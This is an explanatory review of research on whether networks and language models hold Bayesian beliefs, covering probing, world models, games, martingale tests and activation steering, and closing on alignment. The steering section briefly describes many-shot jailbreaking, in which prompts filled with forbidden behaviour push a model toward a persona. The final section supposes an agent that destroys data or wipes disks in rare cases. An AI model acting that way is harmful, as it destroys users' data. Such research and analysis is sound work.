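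The dimension count in *Transformers learn factored representations* meets this standard, since the processes that generate the data determine both the ten dimensions predicted for the factored form and the 242 for the joint belief. The prediction held less well for other architectures. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed about ten dimensions to capture 95% of the variation, but one with 64 units needed about 16, even though both were too small to represent the joint belief. The theory also doesn't predict how long a network will keep the factored form when noise makes that form less accurate.

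Piotrowski and colleagues developed part of their explanation of attention after observing trained networks. They noticed that the weights fell by a factor of about 1 − 3x per step, and took this as a clue to what the attention was computing. The lengths of the vectors and the need for a second head follow from the formula. The formula wrongly predicted the direction of the input vectors at the first two positions, which pointed the opposite way. The researchers have no formula for how the perceptron converts constrained beliefs into exact ones.

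Mingard and colleagues calculated their posterior from the architecture and the training data, without using the trained networks. Their result is therefore a forecast, but only of how often each set of labels appears over many training runs.

The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues depends more on fitting. Without the exponent β, it penalized memorization far too heavily, and without α, it predicted that memorization would begin much too early. In three of the 72 combinations, the researchers also multiplied the generalizing predictor's file size by five, because the compressed files did not reflect how readily the networks memorized a few items. But once fitted, the formula implied that the time before a network switches to memorizing grows faster than the number of tasks. The trained networks followed the predicted curve except at the last two points, where they switched later than predicted.

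Those networks had a learning rate that decreased during training. With a constant rate, networks tended to stop partway between the two predictors, although the formula predicts that they will eventually memorize completely. A decreasing rate did not always fix this. In one regression experiment, it made the networks match the formula when the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises, lasted 500 steps, but not when it lasted 5,000. The formula is therefore a better guide to which predictor a network will move towards than to how close it will get.

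## Whether a belief that can be decoded is used

A probe can recover the ideal posterior from a network that only retains its input, so Kalburge and Lengyel also test what information a network has discarded. From their experiments, they revise an influential claim about small networks that combine noisy evidence.

### Weighing noisy cues

Two instruments measure the same position. One reads 10 with a variance of 1, and the other reads 14 with a variance of 4. With no other information, an ideal observer weights each reading in proportion to the inverse of its variance. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the estimate is 10.8, with a posterior variance of 0.8.

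Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained small networks on nine tasks from perception research, including this one. The reliability of the cues changed from trial to trial, and the networks were given only the right answer as feedback, never a probability. They came close to ideal performance on every task and handled combinations of reliabilities that were absent from training. One network was trained on 50 examples in which both cues were equally reliable. When one cue's signal was up to five times as strong as the other's, the network's typical error was 10.9% above the ideal.

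These networks output only the estimate, 10.8. To test whether the hidden layer also held the variance, Orhan and Ma ran the three-cue experiment described at the start of the report. If a third cue reads 16 with a variance of 0.8, the right answer is 13.4, halfway between 10.8 and 16. A network that received only the number 10.8 would lack the variance needed to weight it correctly against the third cue. The combined network came close to the ideal, and Orhan and Ma concluded that probabilistic inference "emerges naturally" in generic networks.

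Kalburge and Lengyel accept that such networks behave almost ideally, but a layer that merely copies its input would pass the three-cue test too. They therefore repeated three of the tasks with stricter measurements:

- cue combination, as in the example;
- coordinate transformation, where the network estimates the sum of two separate quantities;
- Kalman filtering, where a recurrent network tracks a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

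They trained one probe to recover the posterior from the hidden layer and another to recover the raw input. Both probes were neural networks with hundreds of units, because a weaker probe might miss information that was present. For comparison, they applied the same probes to a "copycat" layer that holds the input and to a layer they had built to hold only the posterior. If a network reduces its input to a belief, its hidden layer should resemble the posterior-only layer, and the probes should recover the posterior from it but not the input.

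In cue combination and coordinate transformation, the probes recovered the posterior reasonably well from the networks' 200 hidden units, but they also recovered the input about as well as they did from the copycat. The networks had rearranged their input to suit the answer without reducing it to a belief. Smaller hidden layers did not help. Four numbers are enough to describe the posterior in cue combination, but as Kalburge and Lengyel cut the layer from 200 units to 6, the networks became less accurate and lost information about their uncertainty.

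Kalburge and Lengyel also tried a linear probe, to check whether the networks stored an easily readable belief alongside their input. In cue combination, it worked on both the trained network and the copycat. In coordinate transformation, it did better on the trained network than on the copycat, but it trailed the powerful probe by about as much as it had before training. In Kalman filtering, the networks showed no consistent sign of a linearly readable belief.

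### Tracking with a small memory

Kalman filtering is the most demanding of the three tasks because a recurrent network cannot reread old measurements. At each step the hidden quantity shrinks to 0.75 of its value, and random noise with a variance of 0.5 is added. The network then receives a measurement. The variance of the measurement noise is fixed within a sequence of 40 steps but takes one of five values between 0.25 and 1.25, and the network does not know which. If an ideal filter knew that this variance was 1, it would settle into the rule

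new estimate = 0.43 × old estimate + 0.42 × new measurement

This filter has to carry only one number from step to step. When the noise level is unknown, the ideal memory also has to include an estimate of how reliable the measurements are.

Kalburge and Lengyel gave their network 13 recurrent units because a filter restricted to the last 13 measurements matches the full one almost perfectly. The copycat was a buffer holding those 13 measurements. The network tracked the hidden quantity accurately. It discarded old measurements more thoroughly than recent ones, but less thoroughly than the ideal filter does. The posterior was considerably harder to recover from the network than from either comparison layer, and it became harder to recover during training, while the inputs became easier. A five-unit network is too small to hold the measurements that the posterior requires, so it should benefit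 from compressing them. It also performed well, but it kept no better a record of its uncertainty than the buffer did.

A short calculation shows that keeping that record reduces error only slightly in this task. It compares a filter that knows the noise variance with one that always moves halfway from its prediction to the new measurement, however noisy the sequence. The second filter's typical error is about 11% larger when the variance is 0.25 and less than 4% larger at the other four noise levels. Squared-error training therefore only weakly favors networks that track how reliable their measurements are.

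### Why transformers look different

These results may not contradict the belief geometry that Shai and colleagues found in small transformers, because the networks had different training objectives and the researchers applied different tests.

Squared error is lowest when the output equals the mean of the posterior, so beliefs with the same mean can produce the same output. Log loss requires a whole distribution over the next token, which in a process like Mess3 determines the belief. Architecture probably matters less than the loss, because recurrent networks trained on next-token prediction developed the same geometry as transformers.

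Shai and colleagues also tested only whether the belief is a linear function of the activations, not whether the activations contain anything else. A transformer that stores a belief alongside its tokens therefore passes their test but fails the compression test. The low-dimensional activations of networks trained on several processes at once come closer to compression, but a direction with very little variation can still carry information about the input. Kalburge and Lengyel fit their linear probe to the logarithms of the probabilities, while Shai and colleagues fit their regression to the probabilities themselves, so a layer could pass one linear test and fail the other.

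Kalburge and Lengyel also plan to test transformers. The most informative experiment would be to train the same architecture on the same process with each loss, then apply both sets of measurements to each resulting model.

The result also depends on which part of a network researchers examine. Kalburge and Lengyel require compression only in a particular circuit, not in the whole brain, since the eye passes on nearly everything it receives. Their feedforward networks had a single hidden layer, so such a circuit could only be there. Kuo and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards in bandit tasks, and found that a narrow layer came close to a minimal belief while the recurrent layer feeding it kept more of the history than that belief required. Probing only the recurrent layer would have supported the conclusion that the network did not compress its history into a minimal belief.

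### Good outputs from other internals

The counter and the recorder of coin tosses were invented examples of machines with the same outputs but different internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a real pair. Each is a small network that draws one picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. An open-ended evolutionary search had produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull, then displayed the activity of each hidden unit as a separate picture.

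The two sets of hidden pictures looked radically different. In the trained network, information about a single concept was split among disconnected mechanisms, and mechanisms that should have been independent interfered with one another. The evolved network had little of this disorder, and changing its weights varied meaningful features of the image much more cleanly. Kumar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training towards a fixed target tends to produce this disorder, perhaps in large models too. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from a toy domain and that other ways of using gradient descent might avoid it. If beliefs can be split in the same way, a network might track which coin is in play by one mechanism in short sequences and another in long ones, and a probe fitted to short sequences would miss the second mechanism.

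Language models may do arithmetic in a similarly piecemeal way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes their answers to a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range. For 226 + 68, one neuron might raise the probability of every answer from 290 to 299, and another that of every answer ending in 4. Their combined effect is strongest for 294, though neither neuron computes the sum. A probe trained on all the neurons could still recover it.

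In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for a physical law behind a model's good predictions. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had organized its knowledge around masses, positions and velocities should learn this relationship from a few examples.

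The transformer's predictions for our own solar system were poor after training on 1% of the true forces. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One depended on a single mass and ignored the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to a model that received the true masses and distances.

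Vafa and colleagues argue that how a network generalizes from a few examples gives some indication of which description of the world it relies on. A probe does not reveal this, because several different descriptions may be decodable from the same activations. In the board game Othello, their networks tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves. When they trained the networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. An ideal predictor would need to distinguish between such boards, because they can allow different moves later in the game.

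The test has a weakness too, because further training changes the network. A network might use some quantity to predict orbits but store it in a form that the further training fails to exploit. It is also unfair to test the network on the size of the force across solar systems, because that depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the orbit of a planet much lighter than its star. This does not explain the errors in our own solar system, where each planet's mass is constant.

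### Two replies about world models

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialized vector, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud when decoded. A network that cannot measure distances accurately is unlikely to calculate a force that depends on them.

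Liu and colleagues instead supplied continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, so that small errors would not build up. Transformers then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When the researchers also restricted attention to the most recent positions, the transformers developed internal representations of force. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

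A network given only the last two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, whereas a network given the whole path can extend the ellipse instead. These experiments used simpler orbits than Vafa and colleagues did, with a single planet and the same gravitational strength throughout, but they still show that accurate prediction does not by itself favour Newton's description over Kepler's.

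The other reply concerns what should count as a world model. In addition to the conditions on use and on the input described earlier, Li and colleagues require that no equally simple function can read the model from the output. If one could, the task itself would force the network to represent the model. Their example is a network that predicted the next character of product reviews and had a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive. The researchers who found the neuron could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing the neuron's value. Li and colleagues do not require a network to reuse its model on new tasks, and they do not consider perfect outputs sufficient evidence that it has one.

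Li and colleagues also allow for "local" world models, which hold for only some inputs, and for networks that combine a world model with unreliable shortcuts. They cite an Othello network in which other researchers had found both an internal representation of the board and such shortcuts. By this standard, Vafa and colleagues' results are evidence against a world model that carries over to new tasks, but they don't show whether the network uses a narrower one for the task it was trained on.

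### Strategic games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares the beliefs decoded from Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B with the actions these models take in games. In the main game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round. The opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds. For example, choosing A might give the model a payoff of 8 if the opponent chooses A and 2 if the opponent chooses B, while choosing B gives 3 and 6 respectively. If the opponent chooses A 60% of the time, the model's average payoff is 5.6 for A and 4.2 for B.

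Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the opponent's probabilities from the activations just before the model chose. The decoded probabilities were more accurate than those the models gave when asked. In about 95% of games, the best response to the decoded belief would have scored higher than the model's own play. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the opponent scores 100, Llama scored 34.4, and the best response to its decoded belief would have scored 97.5.

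The researchers also pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found. In about 70% of trials in the repeated games, this moved the models' choices towards those they would make against the corresponding opponent, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in a poker game, the result was close to chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but did not reliably increase their payoffs.

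One objection is that the probe may have found only part of a richer representation that governs the choice, in which case a weak response to steering is weak evidence about whether the model uses its belief. Sobotka and colleagues reply that every component of a transformer begins by applying a linear map to the residual stream, so anything a linear probe recovers is also available to the model. They add that the payoff comparison involves no steering, so its result doesn't depend on which representation governs the choice.

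The payoff comparison shows that the models fail to use information that is easy to extract from the prompt, but not that they form a belief and then ignore it. To check whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained equally simple probes on the information in the prompt. These failed to recover the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium strategies, so the models had computed something about both. But they did nearly as well as the activation probes at recovering the opponent's action probabilities, which the payoff comparison uses and which are close to how often the opponent has played each action.

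Some of the bad play had nothing to do with beliefs. In about half of games with randomly drawn payoffs, one action is better whatever the opponent does, so the best choice doesn't depend on beliefs about the opponent. The models also favoured the letter A. They often chose A with a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to the decoded belief, but they were much less likely to choose B when B was best.

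Another result supports the idea that a model can act without the belief researchers look for. In some versions of the game, the opponent was one of two types, which the model could infer from the opponent's past actions. The larger models chose the best response most often in the version where their activations revealed least about the type. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the history and the payoffs, without representing the type.

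The decoded beliefs also became less Bayesian as games went on. The researchers compared each change in the decoded log odds with the change that Bayes' rule requires. In the repeated games, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and the later updates tended to be too small.

### Reasoning before acting

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b over 200 runs and 3,194 steps in a simple maze on a nine-by-nine grid. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it received the grid as text at every step. Probes estimated the probability of each possible state, meaning the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers also fitted a value for each state to the model's moves.

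The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model made, both calculated under the decoded belief. Suppose the belief gives a probability of 0.6 to a cell where moving right is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0, and 0.4 to a cell where the values are reversed. If the model moves up, the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Knowing the true cell would guarantee a value of 1, so perfect information would add 0.4 to the 0.6 expected from moving right.

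| Measurement | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Exact position decoded, new states | 34.8% | 13.1% |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted the decoded belief better, even though that belief had become vaguer. Reasoning therefore did not seem to help by sharpening the model's estimate of its position. By the end of reasoning, the activations may have contained more information about the chosen move and less about the position.

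The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the fitted values. On new states, these values predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately for each condition, so the gap may have narrowed after reasoning partly because the fit was better. Exact positions were also hard to decode, although before reasoning the most likely cell was within one step of the true one 95.5% of the time.

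Changing the written reasoning strongly affected the model's moves. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of about 0.6 or more to the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to. It gave the original move less than 0.17. Adding one sentence in favour of the second most likely move made that move the most likely in every case where the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7.

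Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers chose a window of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, from which they could predict how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction. Replacing the whole window at one layer with activations from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases. The model may still use the information, because the earlier reasoning tokens were not edited and later layers could attend to them. Li and colleagues note that a transformer may read and write a world model at several layers, so an effective intervention may have to change them all.

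In three of its mistakes, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues asked the model these questions separately from the decision, so it may have computed the answer only because they asked.

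## Tests for Bayesian beliefs in language models

The experiments with games and mazes compared a language model's actions with a belief decoded by a probe. Researchers can also test for Bayesian beliefs without a probe, because a Bayesian's predictions must be consistent with one another in certain ways. Some researchers have argued that in-context learning is not Bayesian because it violates one of these constraints, and others have disputed how much the violations matter.

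### An average that should not move

After heads, heads, heads, tails, the two-coin agent gives heads a probability of 0.638 on the next toss. If that toss lands heads, its prediction for the following toss will rise to 0.671. If it lands tails, the prediction will fall to 0.580. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the agent's own probabilities for heads and tails, is 0.638 × 0.671 + 0.362 × 0.580 = 0.638, which equals its present prediction. Statisticians call a sequence of predictions with this property a martingale.

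Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give a language model some observations and let it generate more, adding each one to the prompt. If the model is Bayesian, its prediction for a late observation, averaged over many runs, should match its prediction for the first one it generates. Their motivating example is a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the model's average prediction drifts as it generates these results, it is treating invented patients as new evidence about the drug.

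The test assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order is irrelevant, as with repeated tosses of one coin. De Finetti's theorem implies that a predictor treats every order alike exactly when it averages over possible sources, as the two-coin agent does. A predictor that fails the martingale test therefore cannot be a Bayesian of this kind, whatever its prior. It could still be a Bayesian whose model of the data depends on order. For example, the ideal observer of the zero-one-random process fails the test because, after "00", the next bit is always 1 and the one after that is random.

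Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on models released in 2023 or earlier and compared the results with the range that a reference Bayesian model produces. They checked whether the average prediction drifted and whether each generated observation influenced the next one more than later ones. The second check would detect a model that gets the average right but avoids repeating itself.

In the coin experiment, the models saw 50 tosses. Most stayed within the Bayesian range when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they left the range more often when they generated 100 more. In the second experiment, the models saw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, and all except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated from Bayesian behavior. GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions of the task. The third experiment used short text records of patients, in which the probability of a disease was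 0.7 with a certain symptom and 0.3 without it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated here too.

Falck and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were about a coin's bias. A model that is unsure of the bias should generate runs with widely varying shares of heads, and the variation should shrink as it sees more real tosses. The variation shrank more slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than in the Bayesian model. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian model.

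The paper concludes that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. In the coin-flip tests, the evidence comes mostly from long runs, where small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step will go wrong in about 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. Falck and colleagues make the same argument and kept their main tests short for this reason.

The experiments also don't rule out that the models' predictions allow for changes in the source. Suppose a Bayesian is confident that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, but thinks there is a 1% chance before each toss that someone replaces it with a coin of unknown bias. Its probability of heads is 0.698 for the next toss, 0.656 for the 25th and 0.573 for the 100th. This agent would nearly pass a short test but fail a long one. Allowing for such changes should help a model predict text, where topics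 and authors change.

### What sensitivity to order costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exact exchangeability, since reordering the same examples often changes the prediction. They ask how much this order dependence increases log loss.

Suppose the ideal probability of heads is 0.5, and a model predicts 0.6 for half of the possible orders of its input and 0.4 for the other half. The model's average prediction equals the ideal, but on any single order its expected loss is 0.029 bits higher than the ideal. Chlon and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected excess loss on one order equals the excess loss of the averaged prediction plus a nonnegative term for using only one order.

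They then mixed 1% of a uniform guess into each prediction and measured the total excess loss in two Qwen2.5 models after 256 examples. With two possible symbols, the excess loss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits, respectively.

These losses are small, but for a fair coin, 0.020 bits corresponds to predicting heads with a probability of about 0.58. After 256 tosses, an ideal observer would know the bias to within about 0.03. A model with a low average loss could also still be quite sensitive to order. Chlon and colleagues derive a bound under which a model with an excess loss of 0.020 bits could give predictions for two random orders that typically differ by up to 17 percentage points.

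The Qwen models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to a rule that sets each symbol's probability to its frequency so far, especially after few examples. The frequency rule is a weak alternative because it gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. Chlon and colleagues also tried a version that adds one to every count, but that is itself the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior.

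To find the cause of the order effects, they manipulated token positions in a pretrained model and trained a transformer from scratch under controlled conditions. They traced the effects to positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the input. An observer of coin tosses can ignore position, but a language model needs it because word order changes meaning. The excess-loss measurements do not settle the dispute with Falck and colleagues, because they concern the next symbol after real data, while most of the violations with coins appeared in long runs that the models had generated themselves.

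### One formula for examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a Bayesian model to predict behaviour instead of testing a general constraint. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were something it would say. Before each question they put up to 128 similar questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath. After a few examples the model usually still gave its normal answers, but as the number grew it switched to the persona fairly suddenly. Attackers exploit this effect in many-shot jailbreaking by filling a prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour.

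Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations in one layer. The vector is the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of answers. They propose that the log odds of an answer that fits the persona are

log odds = b + a × m + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. They interpret b as the model's prior, the steering term as a change to that prior, and the last term as the evidence from the examples.

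Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the probability of the persona's answer is 12% after 16 examples, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the probability reaches 50% after 16 examples instead of 36. The formula thus predicts both the sudden switch to the persona's answer and how much steering changes the number of examples needed to cause it.

The fit uses four free parameters (a, b, γ and α) for each combination of model and data set. Bigelow and colleagues fitted them to 725 averages, one for each pairing of 29 steering strengths with 25 example counts, and each average covered 100 prompts. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula also did well on Llama-3.1-70B (0.98) and on a task where the model had to learn switched sentiment labels (0.96).

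The fit used only four parameters for 725 values, but the test was fairly easy because most of the omitted steering strengths lay between others that the fit included, and the model's behaviour barely changed over much of the range. A harder test would be to measure the effect of steering without any examples, then predict the whole learning curve at each strength.

The Bayesian interpretation is also less well supported than the formula itself. Without that interpretation, the formula is a logistic regression on steering strength and a power of the number of examples. If the examples are independent, each should add the same amount to the log odds, so α should be zero. Bigelow and colleagues include α because earlier studies found that evidence in prompts counts for less as it accumulates. A Bayesian who considers the examples partly redundant would also discount them, but the paper does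 not derive α from such a belief. The fit also does not show that steering changes the prior, since a constant shift in the log odds could equally represent extra evidence.

The Bayesian account fails when steering is very strong. The model's answers then approach chance even after many examples, although the account predicts that enough evidence will overcome any fixed prior. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that strong steering moves the activations out of the region where they represent the belief linearly.

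### Curved beliefs about numbers

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) examined what such a region looks like. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. A hundred numbers do not form a clear bell shape, so the model seems to start with a prior that favours bell-shaped distributions.

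As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation produced a second curve. A set of linear probes could tell the different means apart, but a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less well the further along the curve it was applied.

The curvature affects steering. When Sarfati and colleagues moved final-layer activations along a straight line from the average for 300 towards the average for 700, the predicted mean changed as intended, but the predicted spread became much too wide. Moving them along the curve kept the spread close to 100.

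An ideal belief would not require this curve. For exact normal distributions with the same spread, the log probabilities change linearly with the mean, up to a shared constant, so a straight line in the final layer would be enough. The curvature therefore reflects how this model represents its predictions, including how they differ from exact normal distributions. The intervention's success is also weak evidence about the use of beliefs in earlier layers, because final-layer activations determine the output directly.

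After 1,000 numbers, Sarfati and colleagues then changed the source's mean from 300 to 700 without warning. The model's predicted mean quickly followed, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

They compared this with an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from a single normal distribution. That observer predicts the running average, so after 100 numbers from the new source its predicted mean is only 336. After 1,000 it is 500, with a standard deviation of 224. The language model adapts much faster, but this does not show that it departs from Bayesian updating, because the observer's assumption rules out the change of source that occurred.

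A different prior explains the fast response. Suppose an observer expects the source to change once in 1,000 numbers, knows that the standard deviation is 100, and thinks the new mean could be anywhere between 0 and 999. A value of 700 has a probability of about 0.0000013 under the old source and 0.001 under a new one. The odds that the source has changed are about 0.75 to 1 after one such number and over 1,000 to 1 after two. If the observer is also unsure about the new standard deviation, its predictions will be too wide at first, like the model's. But 50 numbers are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 10%, so the model may still return to the right spread more slowly than an ideal observer would.

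An experiment with repeated switches also fits this explanation. When the source alternated between the two means every 1,000 numbers, the model adapted faster to later switches, as a Bayesian learning about the pattern of changes would. However, Sarfati and colleagues did not compare the model with an observer who expects changes. To test this explanation, researchers would have to fix the expected rate of change using some sequences, then predict the model's response to others.

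### An axis that tracks uncertainty

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for signs of the same uncertainty in several language models. Their prompts contained up to eight words labelled positive or negative, followed by a new word. They calculated an exact posterior for the underlying share of positive labels, assuming each label is correct 90% of the time. They then found the direction along which the activations in each model's last layer varied most, and compared the activations' positions along it with the posterior.

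The rank correlations were about 0.65 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.70 for Pythia-410M, 0.79 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.80 for Phi-2. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the information that attention uses, the correlation was 0.03.

These figures are correlations with the entropy of the posterior, not with the posterior itself. A set of eight positive labels and a set of eight negative labels give opposite posteriors with the same entropy, so the axis might not distinguish them. The entropy also falls as the number of examples grows, so an axis that represented only the number of examples would correlate with it.

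Agarwal and colleagues addressed the second problem by shuffling the labels among the words. The activations then no longer moved steadily along the axis, which makes simple counting unlikely. But this result creates a different problem, because the posterior in the paper's formula depends only on the numbers of positive and negative labels, which shuffling leaves unchanged. The axis therefore seems to respond to whether the labels suit the words, which this posterior ignores.

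The causal test was negative. Removing the axis from five layers of Pythia-410M at once reduced the correlation between the axis and the model's uncertainty about its next token from 0.27 to 0.07, but changed the match between the model's uncertainty and the ideal by less than 1%. Removing a random direction slightly improved that match. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the inference but does not perform it. The model could still use a belief spread over several directions.

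### Searching Gemma for triangles

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Matthew Levinson searched Gemma-2-9B for beliefs about variables in ordinary text that he had not chosen in advance, whereas the experiments above all start from a quantity the researchers chose. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson grouped 16,384 such features from one layer and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, which is the shape formed by all possible beliefs over three or more states, and he selected 13 candidates.

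A triangle can also appear when each feature simply covers its own part of the space. Levinson therefore checked whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the probabilities of 50 next tokens better than the best single feature did. Five candidates passed this test in at least one region. Three passed near the corners and four in the interior, including two that passed in both.

For comparison, he formed random groups of features and kept the three that met his geometric criteria. According to the abstract and main text, none of the three passed the interior test, and the table lists a p-value of 1.00 for each. The table's caption says that one passed, but this is probably a mistake.

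None of the three random groups passed, but three groups are too few for a strong comparison. If random groups were as likely to pass as the candidates, all five passes would still fall among the 13 candidates 29% of the time. The random groups also had 17 to 51 features each, compared with 4 to 26 for the candidates, so their best single feature may have been harder to beat. The extremely low p-values for some candidates show little more than that position beat the best single feature on all or nearly all 50 tokens. Those 50 comparisons use the same text samples, so they are not independent.

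Steering also supported one candidate, whose corners seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. Pushing the activations towards a corner produced matching text with an average score of 0.419, the highest in the study, while the random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358. But this candidate passed the prediction test only near its corners. In the interior, where a belief would be divided between states, the best single feature predicted better. Levinson notes that an evaluating model could not reliably recognize second-person text from that corner, even without steering. The result suggests that Gemma represents grammatical person in a way that affects its output, but is not good evidence for graded beliefs.

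### A hidden variable planted in text

The search in Gemma had no correct answer to check against. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea created a known answer by steering a teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, as it wrote ordinary text. At every token, he pushed the model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions, each assigned to one of eight hidden states arranged in a ring. At each step, the hidden state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a student model with 110 million weights from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text.

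Jerpelea could calculate the ideal belief because he knew the rules of the ring and could compute the teacher's token probabilities under each direction. The student had only the text. A linear probe on its activations recovered the ideal belief with an R² of 0.49. The probe's most likely state was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing.

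To find out how much of this depended on the ring, he trained a second student on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven states. Tested on text from the ring, the second student reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. Most of the belief that can be recovered therefore does not require knowledge of the ring. A network can get this far by recognizing how each direction affects the text and combining the evidence over several tokens.

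The remaining difference of 0.08 seems to come from the ring. Knowing the ring's rules helps only after the state has changed, and the two students performed equally well when Jerpelea tested only the text before the first change. An observer who knows the rules and is sure of the current state gives each neighbour a probability of 0.025 at the next step, while one who expects jumps to any state gives each neighbour 0.007. Jerpelea did not report how well an ideal observer without knowledge of the ring would do, so it is unclear how much of the possible benefit the first student obtained.

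The student's representation of the states provides clearer evidence for the ring. Jerpelea averaged the first student's activations for each state, using only text before the first change so that traces of earlier states could not influence the result. He then measured how well the eight averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best for the first student, but ranked near the middle for the second student and for one trained on text without steering. The circle accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages, so it was not their main pattern. Jerpelea did not intervene on the activations, so his results do not show whether the student uses the circle to predict the next token.

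## What approximate optimality guarantees for alignment

A system whose beliefs and choices came close to the Bayesian ideal could still be unsafe. Researchers usually measure closeness as an average over a particular set of situations. A system with a good average can still cause rare disasters or fail in situations outside the set, and the average doesn't show which goal the system pursues.

### Rare failures in a good average

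Suppose regret runs from 0 for the best achievable result to 1 for complete failure. An agent that performs perfectly on 999 tasks and fails completely on one has an average regret of 0.001. If it handles a million tasks a day at that failure rate, it fails completely about 1,000 times a day, yet a test of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks would contain no failures 37% of the time. The agent could also fail every request to delete files and have the same average regret, if those requests were one in every 1,000 tasks and it did everything else perfectly. Average regret also doesn't show how serious the failures are, because a wasted afternoon and a destroyed database can both count as complete failure.

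A worst-case bound is stronger, but it can still leave rare events unconstrained. Under the bound from Richens and colleagues, an agent can be competent at every goal up to a certain depth and still treat a command as perfectly safe even though it wipes a disk once in 10,000 uses. This matters for safety because many of the events that developers most want an agent to foresee are rare.

### The coin at the end of the level

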